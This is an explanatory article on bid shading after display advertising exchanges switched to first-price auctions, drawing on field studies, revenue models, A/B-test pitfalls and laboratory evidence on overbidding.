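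For each later bid, they estimated F from auctions in which the same bidder bid for the same creative within a few hours and within 15 cents per thousand impressions of the same amount. The last condition matters because bidders tend to want the same impressions. Suppose m is uniform up to 0.5 for ordinary impressions and up to 1 for popular ones, and a bidder bids 0.3 for ordinary impressions and 0.6 for popular ones. Both bids win 60% of the time. An analyst who compared only the win rates would think the bidder could cut 0.6 to 0.3 without winning less often, but the cut would halve the bidder's wins on popular impressions. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found this kind of link between bids in their data.

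The table gives averages over the 11 creatives, as a percentage of the month before the switch.

| | First month after | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Cost per impression | 134% | 137% | 134% |
| Impressions won | 211% | 262% | 153% |
| Share of auctions won | 109% | 153% | 171% |

Bids fell by only about 5%. In *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization*, a buying platform's program bid about 45% less than it would have without shading when it maximised profit. The 45% isn't a target, because that program bought different impressions for different advertisers.

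After the switch, the implied values averaged at least 30% higher than before, with no downward trend over three months. Alcobendas and Zeithammer conclude that bidders under-shaded on 8 of the 11 creatives. Bids for one of the other three fell by about 30%, and its cost per impression ended slightly below the old level, which looks like a textbook adjustment. The same demand-side platform placed that creative and some of the under-shaded ones, so differences in skill between firms don't fully explain the results.

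The 30% figure is less certain than the finding that bidders shaded too little. Bids for some creatives varied a lot from week to week even before the switch. If we take each creative's highest weekly average bid before the switch as its value, implied values are still at least 10% too high in every week for five creatives and in most weeks for two more. Alcobendas and Zeithammer also try a weaker assumption, that a bidder prefers her bid to a lower one picked at random. The median creative's implied value is then 6% to 15% above its old value. The main estimate is probably too high, because it takes the largest bound over many possible lower bids, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large.

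A seasonal rise in the value of impressions is unlikely, because Alcobendas and Zeithammer find no general upward trend in bids after the first week. Bidders who expected higher prices later might have put a higher value on winning now, but they would also have bought fewer impressions, and these bidders bought about twice as many. Larger budgets are harder to rule out, because they would raise both bids and purchases. It would be an odd coincidence if several advertisers raised their budgets in the week the rules changed, though Alcobendas and Zeithammer do think budget changes explain some of the variation in purchases. They suggest that the platforms weren't paying enough attention to these campaigns.

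The sample also leans towards under-shading. It includes only creatives that received at least a thousand bids every week and whose median bid stayed above the reserve price, so an advertiser who cut her bids below the reserve, or left, would be missing. Alcobendas and Zeithammer warn that their creatives aren't typical of the market, and they have no doubt that bidding has become much more sophisticated since 2019.

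### The same bid under different objectives

Every implied value so far assumes that the bidder maximises profit. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* argues that demand-side platforms often maximise return on investment (profit divided by cost) instead, because advertisers give them a budget and compare them on how well they use it.

Suppose the chance that a bid of b wins is b², as it is against two rivals whose bids are uniform on [0, 1]. A bid of 0.3 then implies these values:

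| What the bidder maximises | Her best bid | Value implied by a bid of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 2v/3 | 0.45 |
| Average ratio of profit to cost | v/2 | 0.60 |
| Number of wins, without paying more than the item is worth | v | 0.30 |

A bidder in the last row makes no mistake by her own standard when she doesn't shade at all, but she would count as under-shading by the profit formula. The field evidence therefore shows that bids were too high to maximize profit, which is a loss to the advertiser only if her goal was profit.

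In the model of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, bidders who maximise return on investment pay the seller less in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, especially when there are few bidders. So a seller whose revenue falls after switching to first-price auctions can't conclude from this alone that the bidders are colluding.

### Average prices after a staggered switch

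Goke and colleagues study average prices rather than individual bids. Publishers on their exchange switched to first-price auctions in batches, so they can compare those that had switched with those that hadn't yet. Immediately after a switch, the price per impression rose by 35% to 75% of its old level relative to the comparison group. These estimates assume that both groups' prices would have moved in parallel without the switch. If the prices were already diverging, the estimates would include that divergence as well as the effect of the switch.

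Prices fell back after the later switches. According to Alcobendas and Zeithammer's summary, the study found that prices returned to their old level within about 60 days, with some sign that they adjusted faster after the more recent switches. Goke and colleagues interpret this as a sign that bidders shaded too little at first and then learned to shade more.

The price jump after a switch from second-price to first-price auctions depends on the number of bidders as well as how much they shade, so it doesn't measure shading directly. Suppose values are uniform. With two bidders, average revenue would rise by 25% if both bid 62.5% of their values, which is most of the way down to the equilibrium share of 50%. With five bidders, the same increase would occur if nobody shaded at all.

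A price jump that fades after the switch to first-price auctions also doesn't prove that bidders learned to shade. If advertisers moved spending away from publishers that had switched and toward publishers that hadn't, prices would fall at the former and rise at the latter, closing the gap even if no one shaded better. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* raises a similar concern about exchanges that switched at different times.

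### Why the two studies disagree about learning

Alcobendas and Zeithammer find the same temporary rise across the whole website where their 11 creatives appeared. They use the same publisher's sites in foreign markets, which switched later, to estimate what the website would have earned under second-price auctions. Prices and revenue rose for about four weeks and returned to normal after the fifth week, though the rise in revenue is statistically significant only in the second and third weeks. Yet the 11 creatives on that website kept costing about 35% more for three months.

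Both can be true, because the average price can recover while some buyers still overpay. If campaigns like these bought a fifth of the impressions at 35% above the old price, the average would return to the old price once everyone else paid about 9% less than before. The other buyers might have shaded more than they needed to, or left. The same four platforms might also have shaded properly on new campaigns but not on old ones.

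Both studies found that bidders shaded too little at first. They disagree about what happened next mainly because Goke and colleagues infer learning from average prices, while Alcobendas and Zeithammer test for it in individual bids. Testing individual bids gives better evidence about any one bidder, but 11 creatives are weak evidence about the market.

### Why short tests mislead sellers

To find out whether first-price auctions would bring in more money, a seller might run an A/B test that applies the new rule to a random share of auctions for a few weeks. Alcobendas and Zeithammer cite a press report that Google tested first price on 10% of its Ad Manager inventory before switching. They warn that such a test probably overstates the long-run gain by a wide margin, because bidders may take months to adjust.

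The test can mislead even if bidders adjust immediately and perfectly. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0, 1], one auction in ten is first-price, and the bidders can't tell which. Each must bid the same amount under both rules, and in equilibrium a bidder with value v bids v/1.1, or about 91% of her value. The seller then averages 0.606 in the first-price auctions and 0.303 in the others, so first price seems to double revenue. Once the seller switches every auction to first price, both bidders bid half their values and average revenue is 0.333, the same as the second-price auctions earned before the test, when bidders bid their values.

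Tests of reserve prices err in the opposite direction. AdExchanger advises publishers not to A/B test their price floors in first-price auctions. In a second-price auction, a floor can raise revenue even if bids stay the same. If a bidder offers 0.6 against a competing bid of 0.2, a floor of 0.4 raises the price she pays from 0.2 to 0.4. In a first-price auction, a floor raises revenue mainly by leading bidders to bid more. If a bidder with a value of 0.6 usually bids 0.3 and doesn't know about the floor, the seller loses the sale, though she might have bid 0.4 if she had known.

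### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can observe shading directly, because they tell each participant how much cash the item is worth to her. In first-price experiments, people usually shade less than the equilibrium formula prescribes for bidders who care only about average profit. They also pay about 5% more than in Dutch auctions, where the price falls until someone accepts it, although the two formats pose the same strategic problem.

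Participants overbid in second-price auctions too, where the best bid is the bidder's value. Kagel and Levin reported in 1993 that 62% of second-price bids were above the bidder's value, 30% were within five cents of it and 8% were below. In an ascending auction, people soon learn to drop out at their values, probably because they can see when staying in would mean buying at a loss. Bidders in a sealed second-price auction can't see this, and those who bid too much often win at a good price anyway.

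If the demand-side platforms had overbid like this before the 2019 switch, their old bids would overstate their values. The comparison by Alcobendas and Zeithammer would then understate the under-shading.

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether risk aversion explains the high first-price bids. A higher bid gives up some profit for a better chance of winning, which appeals to someone who dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a bidder's value is 0.6, m is uniform on [0, 1], and she maximizes the expected square root of her profit. Her best bid is then 0.4, compared with 0.3 if she maximized expected profit. James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker found that a model of this type, with a different degree of risk aversion for each bidder, fitted data from many experiments.

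Glenn Harrison objected in 1989 that overbidding reduced participants' earnings too little to prove anything. In the example, a bidder who cares only about average profit earns 0.0900 from a bid of 0.30 and 0.0864 from a bid of 0.36, which is 4% less. Cox, Smith and Walker, in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, rejected the premise that payoffs are a more natural test of the theory than bids. Harrison's objection also doesn't explain why participants bid too high rather than too low. A bid of 0.24 also earns 0.0864, so careless bidders should bid too low about as often as too high.

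Other evidence suggests that risk aversion isn't the whole explanation. People also bid above their values in second-price auctions, where risk aversion gives them no reason to. Overbidding persists even when experimenters pay bidders in chances to win a fixed prize, which is meant to make them indifferent to risk. Kagel and Levin also saw overbidding in third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. The equilibrium bid there is above the bidder's value, so the winner can lose money, and a risk-averse bidder should bid less than a risk-neutral one.

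But two experiments that varied risk or risk attitudes did find an effect. Füllbrunn, Janssen and Weitzel, in *Risk aversion and overbidding in first price sealed bid auctions*, varied the mix of risk attitudes among the bidders in each market and found that it was significantly linked to overbidding. Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh, in *A pure variation of risk in first-price auctions*, reduced the risk that bidders faced, and overbidding fell significantly. Risk aversion probably explains part of the overbidding in first-price auctions, with something else, perhaps confusion or a wish to win, explaining the rest.

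Risk aversion is a poor explanation for the advertising data. Losing one auction matters little when a program enters millions of small ones, and Alcobendas and Zeithammer think the platforms' software is unlikely to be risk-averse. Human participants and bidding programs both shade too little, but probably for different reasons.

### Checking your own bids

An advertiser who receives minimum-bid reports can run the check on her own records with less guesswork, since she knows her value and her objective. She can take auctions for similar impressions in which she made about the same bid, choose a slightly lower bid, and calculate what each extra win from the higher bid cost her, as in the example with 1,000 auctions. If that cost is above her value, the lower bid would have earned more. The result is less reliable when there are few extra wins, because chance alone moves a count of 100 by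 about 10% either way and a count of 10 by about 30%.

If her exchange reports only wins and losses, her old records will mislead her, because she probably bid low on impressions that few others wanted. She should instead choose at random between two bids, such as 0.5 and 0.6, on impressions of the same kind and compare the profits.

A rising price per impression is a weaker sign, since her rivals may just be bidding more. The rise is more suspicious if her bids have barely changed since the switch and she is winning a larger share of auctions, as happened with most of the 11 creatives.

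She should run the same check if she leaves the shading to the seller. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* tested one exchange's shading service and found that it left most bids at 90% or more of the original amount. The service won about 15% more impressions than the buyer's own program but earned the buyer 4.3% less profit. The exchange had little reason to cut bids further, because it earns more when they stay high.
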